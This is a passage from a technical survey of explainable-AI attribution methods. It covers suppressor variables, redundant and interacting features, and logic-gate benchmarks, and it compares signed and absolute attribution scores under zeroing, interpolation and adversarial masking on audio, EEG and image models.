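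The signed average over all four samples is 0 for x₁ as well, so it can't tell the sensors apart. Averaging within each class can. When s is 1, x₁ contributes 1 on average and x₂ contributes 0. When s is −1, the averages are −1 and 0. In a linear model whose features average zero overall, this within-class average equals the weight times the feature's average in that class. It therefore shows whether the feature itself differs between the classes, while the absolute average shows how heavily the model uses it. (A feature that differs between classes only in its spread would slip through, because its average is the same in both.)

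Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used the two-sensor example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* to warn neuroscientists against taking a large classifier weight to mean that a brain region is involved in a task, as they often do. The two sensors have weights of equal size, 1 and −1, although only the first picks up the signal.

In their second example, the first channel averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, the second averages 0 in both, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives the uninformative second channel a positive weight, twice the weight of the first. The class has a correlation of 0.83 with the first channel, 0.04 with the second and 0.92 with the weighted sum. The sign of the second weight depends on how the noise is correlated, so it doesn't indicate whether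 the channel's activity rises or falls with the class.

The same thing can happen with measurements taken at different times. A classifier that compares brain activity before and after a stimulus may put a large weight on the activity before it, when the brain can't have responded yet, because the classifier subtracts that activity as a baseline.

To find the channels that do contain the signal, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues convert the weights w into an "activation pattern":

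a = Σₓw / σ²

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the channels and σ² is the variance of the classifier's output. Each entry of a is proportional to the covariance between one channel and the output. In the two-sensor example, the output is s, which covaries with x₁ but not with x₂, so the entry for x₂ is zero.

### How attribution methods score a suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what common explainable AI (XAI) methods give such a feature. In their problem, the class y is 1 or −1, x₁ is y plus noise, and x₂ is noise alone. The two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The best linear classifier has the weights

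w₁ = α and w₂ = −αcs₁/s₂, with α = 1 / √(1 + (cs₁/s₂)²)

The best guess at the noise in x₁, given x₂, is (cs₁/s₂) × x₂, and the classifier subtracts this guess. The factor α only scales the weights to a standard length. With c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, the scores are:

| Method | Informative x₁ | Suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.70 × x₁ | −0.71 × x₂ |
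| Pixel flipping | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Activation pattern | above 0 | 0 |
| FIRM | above 0 | 0 |

Pixel flipping is the rise in squared error after setting the feature's weight to zero, and permutation importance is the rise after shuffling the feature's values between samples. FIRM (feature importance ranking measure) is the standard deviation of the average output at each value of the feature, with the other features varying as they do in the data. For Integrated Gradients, the table gives the feature's weight times its value. Wilming and colleagues instead print a formula with squared values, which can't be right for a linear model, but their conclusion that the suppressor gets a nonzero score still holds.

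The suppressor ranks narrowly first by absolute gradient and last by signed gradient. If the noise correlation were −0.8 instead of 0.8, the suppressor's weight would be +0.71 and it would rank first in both. Neither the signed nor the absolute gradient therefore reliably identifies a suppressor. The methods that give it a score of zero do so because they use the correlations in the data as well as the model.

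Pixel flipping and permutation importance are also the basis of removal tests. Removing x₂ makes the predictions worse, so a method counts as faithful under these tests if it gives x₂ a high score.

### Whether a suppressor is important

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes two definitions of importance. Under the first, a feature is important if it significantly influences the model's decision. Under the second, the paper's preferred definition, an important feature must have a statistical relation to the target. The suppressor x₂ is important only under the first.

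Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, defend the second definition by pointing to how people use the scores. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who knows that age doesn't predict the disease may see a high score for age and reject a sound model. Likewise, a hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute such as sex to remove its influence from another feature. A regulator can't tell from the score whether the model is exploiting the attribute or correcting for it.

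Researchers disagree about whether a model "uses" a suppressor at all. If the noise in the two-sensor example rises by 1, both sensors rise by 1 and the output stays the same. But if x₂ alone rises by 1, perhaps because the sensor is faulty, the output falls by 1. One side of the dispute considers changes that the noise would cause, while the other considers a change to a single input with the others held fixed.

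Attribution methods and removal tests make the second kind of change, which is also the relevant kind for someone who wants to know what the model responds to. By that standard, x₂ matters as much as x₁. *Explainable AI needs formalization* accepts that a developer who wants to delete unused features needs to know every feature the model uses. Deleting x₂ from the model in the first table would give half of the outputs the wrong sign.

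It is less clear how often suppressors mislead people in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, responded to the warning about weight maps using recordings from electrodes inside the skull of a resting epilepsy patient. They invented a two-condition experiment, added an artificial signal to some of the 38 channels in one condition, and ranked the channels by average absolute classifier weight. Channels without the signal ranked misleadingly high mainly when the signal was weak, and rarely reached the top ten.

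This suggests that the minimal examples exaggerate the practical problem. However, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did not vary the correlation between channels, which gives a suppressor its weight. Their classifiers also had only 116 trials to learn the correlations among 38,038 features, so they may not have learned to cancel much noise.

On photographs, a high absolute score may be unrelated to suppression. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same pictures. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on no pictures in the third. In the second version the watermark doesn't help predict the class, but a network might need to subtract it to detect the animal underneath.

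Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, took absolute values, and divided the average score in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had depended on the class during training explained at most 3%. Yet the networks from the first version clearly relied on the watermark, because their AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer matched the class. The absolute scores mostly reflected how visible the watermark was. Clark and colleagues did not test whether signed scores would have separated the three kinds of network.

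### Redundant features

A highly informative feature can score low because another feature carries the same information. Suppose x₁ and x₂ always equal the target. The models x₁, x₂, ½x₁ + ½x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ then make identical predictions on such data, but the weight of x₂ is 0, 1, ½ and −2 respectively. In the last model, x₂ has a negative contribution whenever the target is positive, even though it is a perfect copy of the target. The score reflects how one model splits the weight between the copies and gives little indication of how informative x₂ is.

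In a nonlinear model, both copies can score zero. Suppose an alarm sounds if either of two smoke detectors goes off, and both have gone off. Ignoring either one alone leaves the alarm on, so a method that removes one feature at a time gives both a score of zero, even though ignoring both would turn the alarm off. Taking absolute values doesn't help, because both scores are already zero.

Redundancy also affects removal tests, and the effect depends on the order of removal. Suppose one ranking puts both detectors above an irrelevant input, and another puts the irrelevant input between them. If the test removes the lowest-ranked features first, the alarm stays on until the last removal under both rankings. If it removes the highest-ranked features first, the alarm stops after two removals under the first ranking and after three under the second. A ranking that puts only one of the two detectors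 at the top therefore loses nothing when the lowest-ranked features go first, but scores worse when the highest-ranked go first. Schwenke and Atzmueller remove the lowest-ranked features first to avoid penalising such rankings.

### AND, OR and XOR

The alarm is an OR gate, whose output is true if at least one input is true. The output of an AND gate is true if both inputs are true, and the output of an XOR gate is true if exactly one is. With 1 for true and 0 for false, OR is the function a + b − ab, AND is ab, and XOR is a + b − 2ab. The table gives each input's score for the output "true" when both inputs are true. By symmetry, a and b always get the same score.

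| Gate | Output | Gradient | Removing one input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| XOR | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The removal column gives the drop in output when one input becomes 0. Under XOR, this raises the output from 0 to 1, so the score is −1 although the gate depends on both inputs. The cutoff would change this score to 0, and taking the absolute value would change it to 1. If the scores were for the output "false" instead, they would be +1 and the cutoff would not change them.

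Integrated Gradients gives zero for XOR because the positive and negative gradients cancel along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), as they did for x(1 − x). For OR it gives ½ to each input, so it detects the redundant inputs that the other two methods miss. No column fully describes how the output depends on the inputs, because one number per input can't show that the effect of a depends on b.

XOR is also a problem for the rule that an important feature must be statistically related to the target. If a and b are independent coin flips, the output is true half the time whatever a is. Neither input alone is related to the output, so the rule would exclude both, along with the suppressor, even though the two inputs together determine the output. *cc-Shapley* (2026), a paper on attribution and causal structure, likewise points out that interacting variables can create information that no single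 variable contains.

This matters because *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists discovering unknown gene interactions among the intended purposes of attribution. Few real interactions are as evenly balanced as two coin flips, so most of the genes involved would probably still be related to the disease on their own. But the rule can't be a general definition of importance for models that learn interactions.

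### The logic-gate experiments

Schwenke and Atzmueller built their logical puzzles from these gates. They made 21 datasets from seven designs, each with AND, OR or XOR as the final gate. In most designs, several small gates feed the final one. They generated every possible combination of inputs and trained small convolutional networks and transformers on them. About 75% of the networks reached 100% accuracy, and the main results use only those networks.

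A sample counts as a failure if at least one needed input scores below the highest-scoring irrelevant input. The test uses this threshold instead of zero because many methods score irrelevant inputs above zero. Which inputs are needed depends on the sample's values. For example, all of an AND gate's inputs are needed to establish that it is true, but one false input is enough to establish that it is false.

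The table gives the failure rate for ten of the 14 methods, averaged over the two classes, with the best way of reading each method's scores.

| Method | Best reading | Samples that fail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Absolute | 26.4 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Absolute | 27.6 |
| Deconvolution | Absolute | 31.9 |
| DeepLIFT | Cutoff | 32.2 |
| Feature permutation | Cutoff | 35.1 |
| KernelSHAP | Cutoff | 45.2 |
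| LRP | Cutoff | 46.0 |
| Grad-CAM | As they stand | 46.5 |
| Attention | As they stand | 48.1 |
| SHAP-IQ | As they stand | 51.9 |

Even the best method ranked a needed input too low in more than a quarter of samples. For comparison, a random ranking of two needed and two irrelevant inputs would fail five times out of six. All the methods had trouble with XOR. Many did worse when several inputs were needed together than when any one of several was enough, but Grad-CAM did worse when any one was enough.

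The three methods that did best with absolute values also have the three lowest failure rates. Because the rows compare different methods, this does not show that absolute values cause the low rates. Schwenke and Atzmueller report which reading did better for each method but not by how much, and they chose the reading using the same measure that the table reports.

That measure may also favour the cutoff, because it doesn't count ties as failures. Suppose a needed input scores −3 and an irrelevant one −1. The signed scores fail because the needed input ranks lower. Taking absolute values corrects the ranking. The cutoff sets both scores to zero, which removes the failure but no longer distinguishes the two inputs. A method that scored every input zero would never fail by this measure. Ties may therefore explain part of the cutoff's success with DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP.

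KernelSHAP did best with the cutoff and SHAP-IQ with the scores as they stand, even though both estimate Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the groups of other features it could join. This makes the result harder to generalise. Schwenke and Atzmueller suggest that the methods' different baselines may explain the difference. If so, the best way to read the scores depends on implementation details and may change with the dataset.

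The known answers also describe the puzzle rather than the trained network. A network can classify every sample correctly while its logits still shift slightly with the irrelevant inputs. An attribution method that reflects these shifts describes the network accurately, but the test may count it as wrong. Because the inputs are independent of each other, the datasets contain no suppressors or duplicated measurements, both of which are common in real data.

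Tests with known answers give clearer evidence about retraining. Schwenke and Atzmueller masked every input that scored no higher than the yardstick and trained new networks on the rest. They used the truth tables to calculate what share of samples could be classified from the remaining inputs alone. The new networks' accuracy exceeded this share by an average of 22 percentage points for Integrated Gradients and 54 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. Allowing for informed guesses reduced the gaps to 14 and 20 points. The networks had apparently learned from the pattern of masked positions, which confirms under controlled conditions that removing inputs can itself add information about the class.

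### Why tests must examine low-scored features

A test that removes only the top-ranked features can overlook needed features at the bottom of the ranking. Simic, Sabol and Veas (2022), in *Perturbation Effect*, argue that such a test is also misleading about the features at the top. On time series, they found that a large performance drop after removing high-scored features is not enough to show that those features were relevant, because unsuitable replacement values can cause such a drop by themselves.

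*A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) describes cases in which a minimal change took the predicted probability from 1 to 0, whichever points were replaced. In such cases, a fast fall under MoRF is uninformative unless the output stays high under LeRF. The same researchers' Perturbation Effect Size measures how consistently a method separates important from unimportant features across a dataset. Their Decaying Degradation Score measures how large the separation is by comparing the MoRF and LeRF curves, with more weight on the first removals, which involve the features ranked most or least important. The 2025 paper combines the two measures into one index, applies it to 12 attribution methods, five network architectures and 23 replacement rules, and finds that no method or rule was best in every case.

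With signed scores, the output may stay high under LeRF only because the first features removed had negative contributions. To test whether low-scored features are unimportant, researchers have to remove the features with the smallest absolute scores first, or count rises in the output as well as falls.

### A high score for a time step the model ignores

Dropping the sign doesn't guarantee that a score measures what the model responds to. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) proves that a global score based on absolute values can credit a time step with no direct effect on the output. In its example, the second step of a series depends on the first, x⁽²⁾ = δx⁽¹⁾ + ε, where ε is independent noise with mean zero. The model, f = βx⁽²⁾, reads only the second step. The score of step t is its average absolute marginal influence:

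Φₜ = E| E[f | x⁽ᵗ⁾] − E[f] |

This is how far the expected output moves, on average, once the value of step t is known. Knowing x⁽¹⁾ changes the expected value of x⁽²⁾ to δx⁽¹⁾ and the expected output to βδx⁽¹⁾, so

Φ₁ = |βδ| × E| x⁽¹⁾ − E[x⁽¹⁾] |

This is above zero whenever β and δ are nonzero and x⁽¹⁾ varies, even though the model does not use x⁽¹⁾. The score is misleading because it lets the other step vary along with the one being scored, not because it takes the absolute value. Without the absolute value, the positive and negative shifts would average to zero for every step, including the one the model uses.

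If the model also reads the first step, so that f = βx⁽²⁾ + γx⁽¹⁾, the factor |βδ| becomes |βδ + γ|. When γ = −2βδ, the first step gets the same score as when the model ignored it. When γ = −βδ, it gets zero, although the model uses it to cancel the predictable part of x⁽²⁾. The first step is then a suppressor, and it scores zero for the same reason that suppressors do under FIRM. A measure that correctly shows that a suppressor is unrelated to the target can therefore give a nonzero score to a step the model ignores and zero to a step it reads.

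The paper says that the result extends to SHAP and TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences, but its experiments don't support this claim. The table gives the first step's score in each experiment.

| Method | Model ignores the first step | Model reads the first step |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 |
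| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Of these five methods, only ShapTime credited the step that the model ignored. WinIT missed a step that the model did read. It replaces removed values with realistic ones drawn from a learned model of the data.

In a further experiment, the second step was an exact multiple of the first, x⁽²⁾ = δx⁽¹⁾, and the model was βx⁽²⁾ + γ(x⁽²⁾ − δx⁽¹⁾). The bracketed term is zero for every input in the data, so the paper counts Integrated Gradients' score of 0.20 for the first step as an error. But changing x⁽¹⁾ alone would change the output, and the score accurately reflects this. As with the suppressor, whether the score is an error depends on whether one considers changes to a single input or only inputs that could occur in the data.

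## Signed and unsigned scores compared on audio, EEG and images

Real sounds, brain recordings and photographs have no known correct attributions, so researchers have to use removal tests to compare signed and unsigned scores on them. The result depends on what replaces a removed feature. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, compared signed scores with their absolute values on audio and EEG under three masking operators. Absolute scores usually did better under one operator, and signed scores often did better under the other two.

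### The Adversarial Information Masking study

The study covers three image datasets, three audio datasets and three EEG datasets. All the models are convolutional networks. Some audio models take the raw waveform as input, and others take a spectrogram, which shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency and moment.

| Input | Datasets | Models | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Oxford-IIIT Pet, ImageNet, BrainMRI | ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0, RepVGG-B0 | Pixels |
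| Audio waveforms | AudioMNIST, ESC-50, MSoS | AudioNet, Res1dNet31 | Time windows |
| Audio spectrograms | AudioMNIST, ESC-50, MSoS | AlexNet, CNN14 | Points in time and frequency |
| EEG | SMR, ERN, SSVEP | EEGNet, SCCNet, InterpretableCNN | Channels, time windows or frequency bands |

AudioMNIST contains spoken digits, and the other two audio datasets contain everyday and environmental sounds. The EEG datasets record people imagining movements (SMR), reacting to errors (ERN) and watching flickering lights (SSVEP). Hsieh and colleagues trained a separate EEG model for each person and repeated the training with five random seeds.

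For audio and EEG, the study tested signed and absolute versions of the gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, along with SmoothGrad-Squared and a random ranking. For images, it took the absolute values of all the maps, so it does not compare signed and absolute scores there.

The three masking operators are:

- Zeroing, which replaces removed features with zero.
- Interpolation, which estimates a removed feature from what surrounds it. It extends a method from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). An EEG channel or a point in a spectrogram gets a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. A time window gets a random curve that meets the real signal at the start, middle and end of the window. A frequency band gets amplitudes from a smooth curve fitted to the rest of the spectrum.
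- Adversarial Information Masking (AIM), which uses values from an adversarial copy of the input. To make this copy, Hsieh and colleagues change the input in ten small steps, each of which aims to increase the model's loss. They limit the total change to an amount that just brings performance down to chance when the copy replaces the whole input. The test then copies over only the features it wants to remove.

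Hsieh and colleagues remove features in both orders and plot the model's performance. AOC is the area over the curve when the most relevant features go first, and AUC is the area under the curve when the least relevant go first. Higher is better for both. They combine the two in the area between the curves:

ABC = AOC + AUC − 1

A random ranking should have an ABC of about 0, because both orders then do the same damage on average.

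### Results under adversarial masking

The table gives the ABC of the gradient under adversarial masking, with standard deviations.

| Features | Signed gradient | Absolute gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Audio waveform, time windows | 0.007 ± 0.009 | 0.261 ± 0.170 |
| Audio spectrogram | 0.003 ± 0.004 | 0.427 ± 0.127 |
| EEG, channels | 0.002 ± 0.002 | 0.137 ± 0.037 |
| EEG, time windows | 0.007 ± 0.011 | 0.048 ± 0.046 |
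| EEG, frequency bands | 0.258 ± 0.067 | 0.145 ± 0.117 |

In the first four rows, the signed gradient separates the two removal orders no better than a random ranking. The absolute gradient does much better on audio and EEG channels, and slightly better on EEG time windows. The signed gradient does better only on frequency bands, probably because taking the absolute value of a wave doubles its apparent frequency and so gives the wrong band a high score.

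Across the four methods and five kinds of feature, the absolute version has a higher ABC than the signed version in 16 of 20 comparisons. The four exceptions are all on frequency bands. For Integrated Gradients, the signed and absolute results are 0.022 and 0.174 on waveforms, and 0.030 and 0.252 on spectrograms.

The standard deviations measure how much results vary between datasets and models. They are large for the absolute gradient, especially on EEG time windows, where the deviation (0.046) is about as large as the average. However, both versions ran on the same datasets and models, so the difference between them may vary less than these figures suggest.

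### Reversals under zeroing and interpolation

Signed scores often do better under the other two operators. In the first three rows of the next table, they beat the absolute scores, which did better under adversarial masking. The result is unchanged for EEG frequency bands, where the signed gradient does better, and for waveforms, where the absolute scores do. The last two columns show ABC recomputed from the published averages of AOC and AUC.

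| Features and operator | Method | Signed ABC | Absolute ABC | Signed, recomputed | Absolute, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram, interpolation | Gradient | 0.657 ± 0.299 | 0.367 ± 0.138 | 0.457 | 0.355 |
| EEG channels, zeroing | Integrated Gradients | 0.500 ± 0.356 | 0.207 ± 0.152 | 0.458 | 0.146 |
| EEG time windows, zeroing | Integrated Gradients | 0.501 ± 0.223 | 0.395 ± 0.174 | 0.195 | 0.160 |
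| EEG frequency bands, zeroing | Gradient | 0.718 ± 0.157 | 0.489 ± 0.191 | 0.371 | 0.147 |
| Waveform, zeroing | Integrated Gradients | 0.142 ± 0.132 | 0.302 ± 0.297 | 0.142 | 0.297 |
| Waveform, interpolation | Integrated Gradients | 0.153 ± 0.057 | 0.307 ± 0.219 | 0.146 | 0.302 |

The published and recomputed values should agree, because a formula that only adds and subtracts gives the same result whether it is applied before or after averaging. Under adversarial masking they differ by at most about 0.05, but under the other two operators some differ by 0.2 or more. Recomputing doesn't change the winner in any row of the table, but it shrinks some of the gaps. The signed gradient's lead on spectrograms falls from 0.290 to 0.102, well within the spread between datasets and models.

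The reversal on EEG channels is better supported. With zeroing, signed Integrated Gradients scores lead their absolute values by about 0.3, however the lead is calculated. With adversarial masking, the same signed scores have an ABC of 0.010, compared with 0.120 for their absolute values. Both tests use the same models and scores, so the reversal must come from the masking operator.

### What each masking operator rewards

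The gradient helps explain these reversals, because it predicts how the output responds to a small change. If a test replaces the value xᵢ of each feature in a set S with a new value rᵢ, the output changes by approximately

Δf ≈ Σ (rᵢ − xᵢ) × gᵢ, summed over the features in S

where gᵢ is the gradient of the output with respect to feature i. This is a first-order approximation, meaning that it ignores how the gradients themselves change as the features change.

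Zeroing sets every rᵢ to 0, so removing a feature changes the output by −xᵢgᵢ, the negative of its gradient × input score. The output falls fastest when the features with the highest signed scores are removed first, and it stays highest when those with the lowest signed scores are removed first. To first order, no other ranking produces a larger gap in output between the two removal orders, so zeroing favors signed contributions.

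Adversarial replacement instead chooses each rᵢ to increase the loss L. With a single step of size ε, the new value is

rᵢ = xᵢ + ε × sign(∂L/∂xᵢ)

and the change in the loss is approximately

ΔL ≈ Σ ε × sign(∂L/∂xᵢ) × ∂L/∂xᵢ = ε × Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

No term in this sum is negative, so replacing a feature never lowers the loss, whatever the sign of its gradient. Features are therefore best ranked by the size of the loss gradient. For the usual loss, −log p, this ranking matches the one given by the size of the gradient of the correct class's probability, but not necessarily the one given by the gradient of its logit.

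The linear model f = 3a − 2b + 0.5c from the first section shows the difference. For the input a = 1, b = 2, c = −4, an adversarial step that lowers the output moves a down to 0.9, b up to 2.1 and c down to −4.1.

| Feature | Gradient | Change in output if set to zero | Change in output after an adversarial step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | −3 | −0.3 |
| b | −2 | +4 | −0.2 |
| c | 0.5 | +2 | −0.05 |

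Under zeroing, b should rank last because removing it raises the output most. It should rank second under adversarial replacement, because changing b lowers the output nearly as much as changing a.

Interpolation changes the output by −(xᵢ − rᵢ)gᵢ, where rᵢ is an estimate based on the surrounding values. This favors signed contributions that use that estimate as their baseline. None of the methods in the study uses such a baseline, so we can't clearly predict from the formula which of them should perform best.

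The signed gradient may succeed on spectrograms because the informative points are mostly louder than their neighbours. If so, xᵢ − rᵢ is mostly positive at those points and the gradient has the same sign as the contribution, so removing the points with the highest signed gradients should do a lot of damage. The AOC fits this explanation, at 0.724 for the signed gradient, 0.578 for the absolute gradient and 0.390 for a random ranking. The absolute gradient has the higher AUC (0.777 against 0.733), so the signed gradient is better only when the most relevant points are removed first.

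### How well the predictions fit

The prediction for adversarial masking fits most of the audio and EEG results. Absolute scores do better in all 16 comparisons on features other than frequency bands. The formula also implies that the absolute gradient should do better than the absolute value of gradient × input, because the damage doesn't depend on the size of xᵢ. This holds for four of the five kinds of feature, but not for EEG time windows (0.048 against 0.063).

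The prediction fails on images. Under adversarial masking, the absolute gradient's ABC is 0.362, compared with 0.533 for Grad-CAM, even though Grad-CAM produces only a coarse map. The size of the perturbation may explain this. Hsieh and colleagues take ten steps and allow enough change to reduce the model's performance to chance, so the gradient at the original image may predict the total effect poorly.

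An earlier test with much smaller changes fits the prediction better. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) used a single adversarial step that changed each pixel value by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then restored the pixels from the highest score down and measured how quickly the class probability recovered. SmoothGrad had the highest average score over 15 combinations of dataset and network, at 0.562, and the gradient came second with 0.544. Grad-CAM scored 0.477 and a random map 0.281. The formula predicts this result for such a small step, provided that the gradient maps were unsigned.

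Zeroing should favour the signed versions of gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. It does on EEG, for both methods and all three kinds of feature. On spectrograms, the signed and absolute versions have nearly the same published ABC, but the absolute versions do better on the recomputed values. The prediction clearly fails on waveforms, where Integrated Gradients has an ABC of 0.142 with signs and 0.302 without, and gradient × input has 0.135 with signs and 0.293 without.

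The waveform failure comes almost entirely from removing the least relevant windows first. In that order, signed Integrated Gradients has an AUC of 0.320, compared with 0.481 for the absolute version and 0.270 for a random ranking. When the most relevant windows go first, the signed and absolute versions do about equally well, with an AOC of 0.822 and 0.816. Zeroing the windows with the most negative scores lowers the model's performance almost as fast as zeroing random windows, although according to the formula it should help the model.

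Silence may partly explain the audio result. A silent window already contains zeros, so zeroing it changes nothing and its contribution is zero. An absolute ranking therefore puts silent windows at the bottom, and the test removes them first without changing the output. A signed ranking puts them above the negative windows, so the test starts with windows that contain sound. Removing evidence against the correct class also can't improve accuracy much when the classifier is already right about most clips. EEG signals are rarely silent and EEG classifiers usually make more mistakes, which could explain why the prediction works better on EEG.

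Zeros can also have their own effect on a model's output. In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) replaced entire spectrograms with zeros and recorded what three audio classifiers detected. Two gave the highest score to "Silence", at 0.608 and 0.327. The third gave it to "Music", at 0.187, although its training had included spectrograms with parts set to zero. Filling the spectrogram with noise made all three detect white noise or static. A test that fills gaps with zeros or noise therefore adds evidence for other classes while removing evidence for the original one.

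They then masked parts of the spectrograms for 1,100 clips and tracked the logits of all 527 classes. Between 41% and 77% of the change in the logits was at right angles to the straight line from the fully masked output to the original output. A method that tracks only one class's logit cannot detect changes in the others. Some of this right-angle change would occur even if every region contributed independently, because different regions support different classes, so it is weaker evidence against the first-order formula than the responses to a fully masked input. These models also take spectrograms, so the findings apply to waveform models only by analogy.

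A similar problem affects other time series. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found that removal tests can work well for one class and poorly for another. They suggest that a classifier may learn to associate a replacement value, such as zero, with one class. Replacing important features with zeros would then strengthen a prediction of that class, even if the scores were correct.

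### Why signed gradients score near zero

There are two main explanations for the near-zero results under adversarial masking. The first is that positive and negative gradients may cancel within a time window. Hsieh and colleagues rank each window by its total score, so cancellation would make the totals uninformative and the ranking close to random. The second is that the ranking is informative but puts features with strong negative gradients last. Adversarial masking does as much damage through these features as through those with strong positive gradients, so both removal orders start with a large loss.

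Suppose four features have gradients of 3, 1, −1 and −3. An adversarial step increases the loss in proportion to 3, 1, 1 and 3. The table gives the total damage after each removal.

| Ranking | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 3, 4, 5, 8 | 3, 4, 5, 8 |
| Absolute | 3, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 5, 8 |
| Random, on average | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |

The signed ranking does the same damage in both orders, so its ABC is zero without any cancellation. An ABC of zero therefore can't show which explanation is right.

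Comparing AOC and AUC with their values for the random ranking can help. If performance fell in direct proportion to the damage, the signed and random rankings would have the same areas here too, because 3 + 4 + 5 and 2 + 4 + 6 are both 12. But suppose performance drops to chance as soon as the damage reaches 3. The signed ranking then causes this drop on the first removal, in either order, while a random ranking often needs two removals. If early damage lowers performance more than later damage, the second explanation predicts a higher AOC and a lower AUC than random, while complete cancellation predicts no difference from random.

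| Features | AOC, random | AOC, signed gradient | AUC, random | AUC, signed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform, time windows | 0.570 | 0.576 | 0.427 | 0.423 |
| Spectrogram | 0.571 | 0.594 | 0.429 | 0.402 |
| EEG, channels | 0.474 | 0.492 | 0.526 | 0.508 |
| EEG, time windows | 0.487 | 0.498 | 0.504 | 0.500 |

All eight differences go in the direction that the second explanation predicts, but the largest is 0.027, and the standard deviations range from 0.06 to 0.15. The results therefore slightly favour strong negative features as the explanation for spectrograms and EEG channels, and barely distinguish the two explanations for time windows. Both explanations could also be true, since partial cancellation would weaken the ranking without making it completely random.

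Ranking windows by the absolute value of their signed totals would separate the two explanations more clearly. This would move strongly negative windows to the top but would not undo any cancellation between positive and negative scores within a window. If the ABC stayed near zero, cancellation would be the likely cause. The absolute scores in the study can't distinguish the two explanations, because taking absolute values before adding both prevents cancellation and moves strongly negative windows up the ranking.

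A third possibility is that whole maps have the wrong sign. In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) trained LaBraM, a large EEG network, five times for each of several tasks and explained it with LRP. In tasks such as detecting heartbeats in the EEG or predicting how excited a person was, the maps from different runs were nearly identical except that some had all their signs reversed. Reversing the signs swaps the two removal orders, so a positive ABC from one run could offset a negative one from another.

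Such offsetting between datasets or models would produce a large standard deviation, but the signed gradient's standard deviations are only 0.002 to 0.011, so the ABC must be close to zero in nearly every combination of dataset and model. Offsetting could still occur between people or training runs within a combination.

### The early drop when the lowest scores go first

Hsieh and colleagues also plotted performance as they removed the least relevant features. With some signed methods, performance fell sharply at the start. They conclude that features with low signed scores may still contain predictive information, especially if the scores are negative. This matches the four-feature example, where the first removal from the bottom loses 3 under a signed ranking and only 1 under an absolute ranking.

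They present the early drop as a finding about waveforms and EEG signals over time, but the curves they plot come from CNN14 on the MSoS sounds. CNN14's input is a spectrogram that divides each short stretch of sound into 64 frequency bands, according to *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier* (2026). The plotted curves are therefore evidence about spectrogram models.

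Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that the masking itself could cause an early drop in performance. This is a serious concern with zeroing, because zeroing random spectrogram points gives an AUC of only 0.154. The signed gradient's AUC is 0.293, so removing the features it ranks lowest does less harm than removing random ones, even if performance falls quickly. With adversarial masking, the signed gradient's AUC (0.402) is slightly below random (0.429), which is better evidence that it ranks important features lowest.

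Even then, an early drop shows only that the model is sensitive to these features. An adversarial step can lower the output by changing any feature with a large gradient, whether or not the feature's actual value is informative about the class.

### Whether adversarial masking is a better test

Hsieh and colleagues prefer adversarial masking partly because it shows less bias with random scores. With adversarial masking, a random ranking has an ABC of at most 0.003 in all the audio and EEG tests, but it reaches 0.088 with interpolation on spectrograms and 0.126 with zeroing on EEG time windows.

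The other reason is consistency. If a test is reliable, the methods that do best when the most relevant features are masked first should also do best when the least relevant are masked first. Hsieh and colleagues measured this agreement with a rank correlation for each dataset, model and kind of feature. Adversarial masking had the highest correlation in 31 of the 48 cases. On images, the correlations with zeroing were negative in six of nine cases, so methods that did well in one order tended to do badly in the other. On ImageNet, though, interpolation was the most consistent, with correlations of 0.756 to 0.818, compared with 0.486 to 0.605 for adversarial masking.

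Consistency is evidence that a test measures something stable, but not that it measures faithfulness in general. According to the first-order formula, adversarial masking measures the size of the gradient in both removal orders, so methods that approximate this size should do well in both, and the two rankings of methods should agree. A researcher who wants to know which features supported a prediction still needs a different measure.

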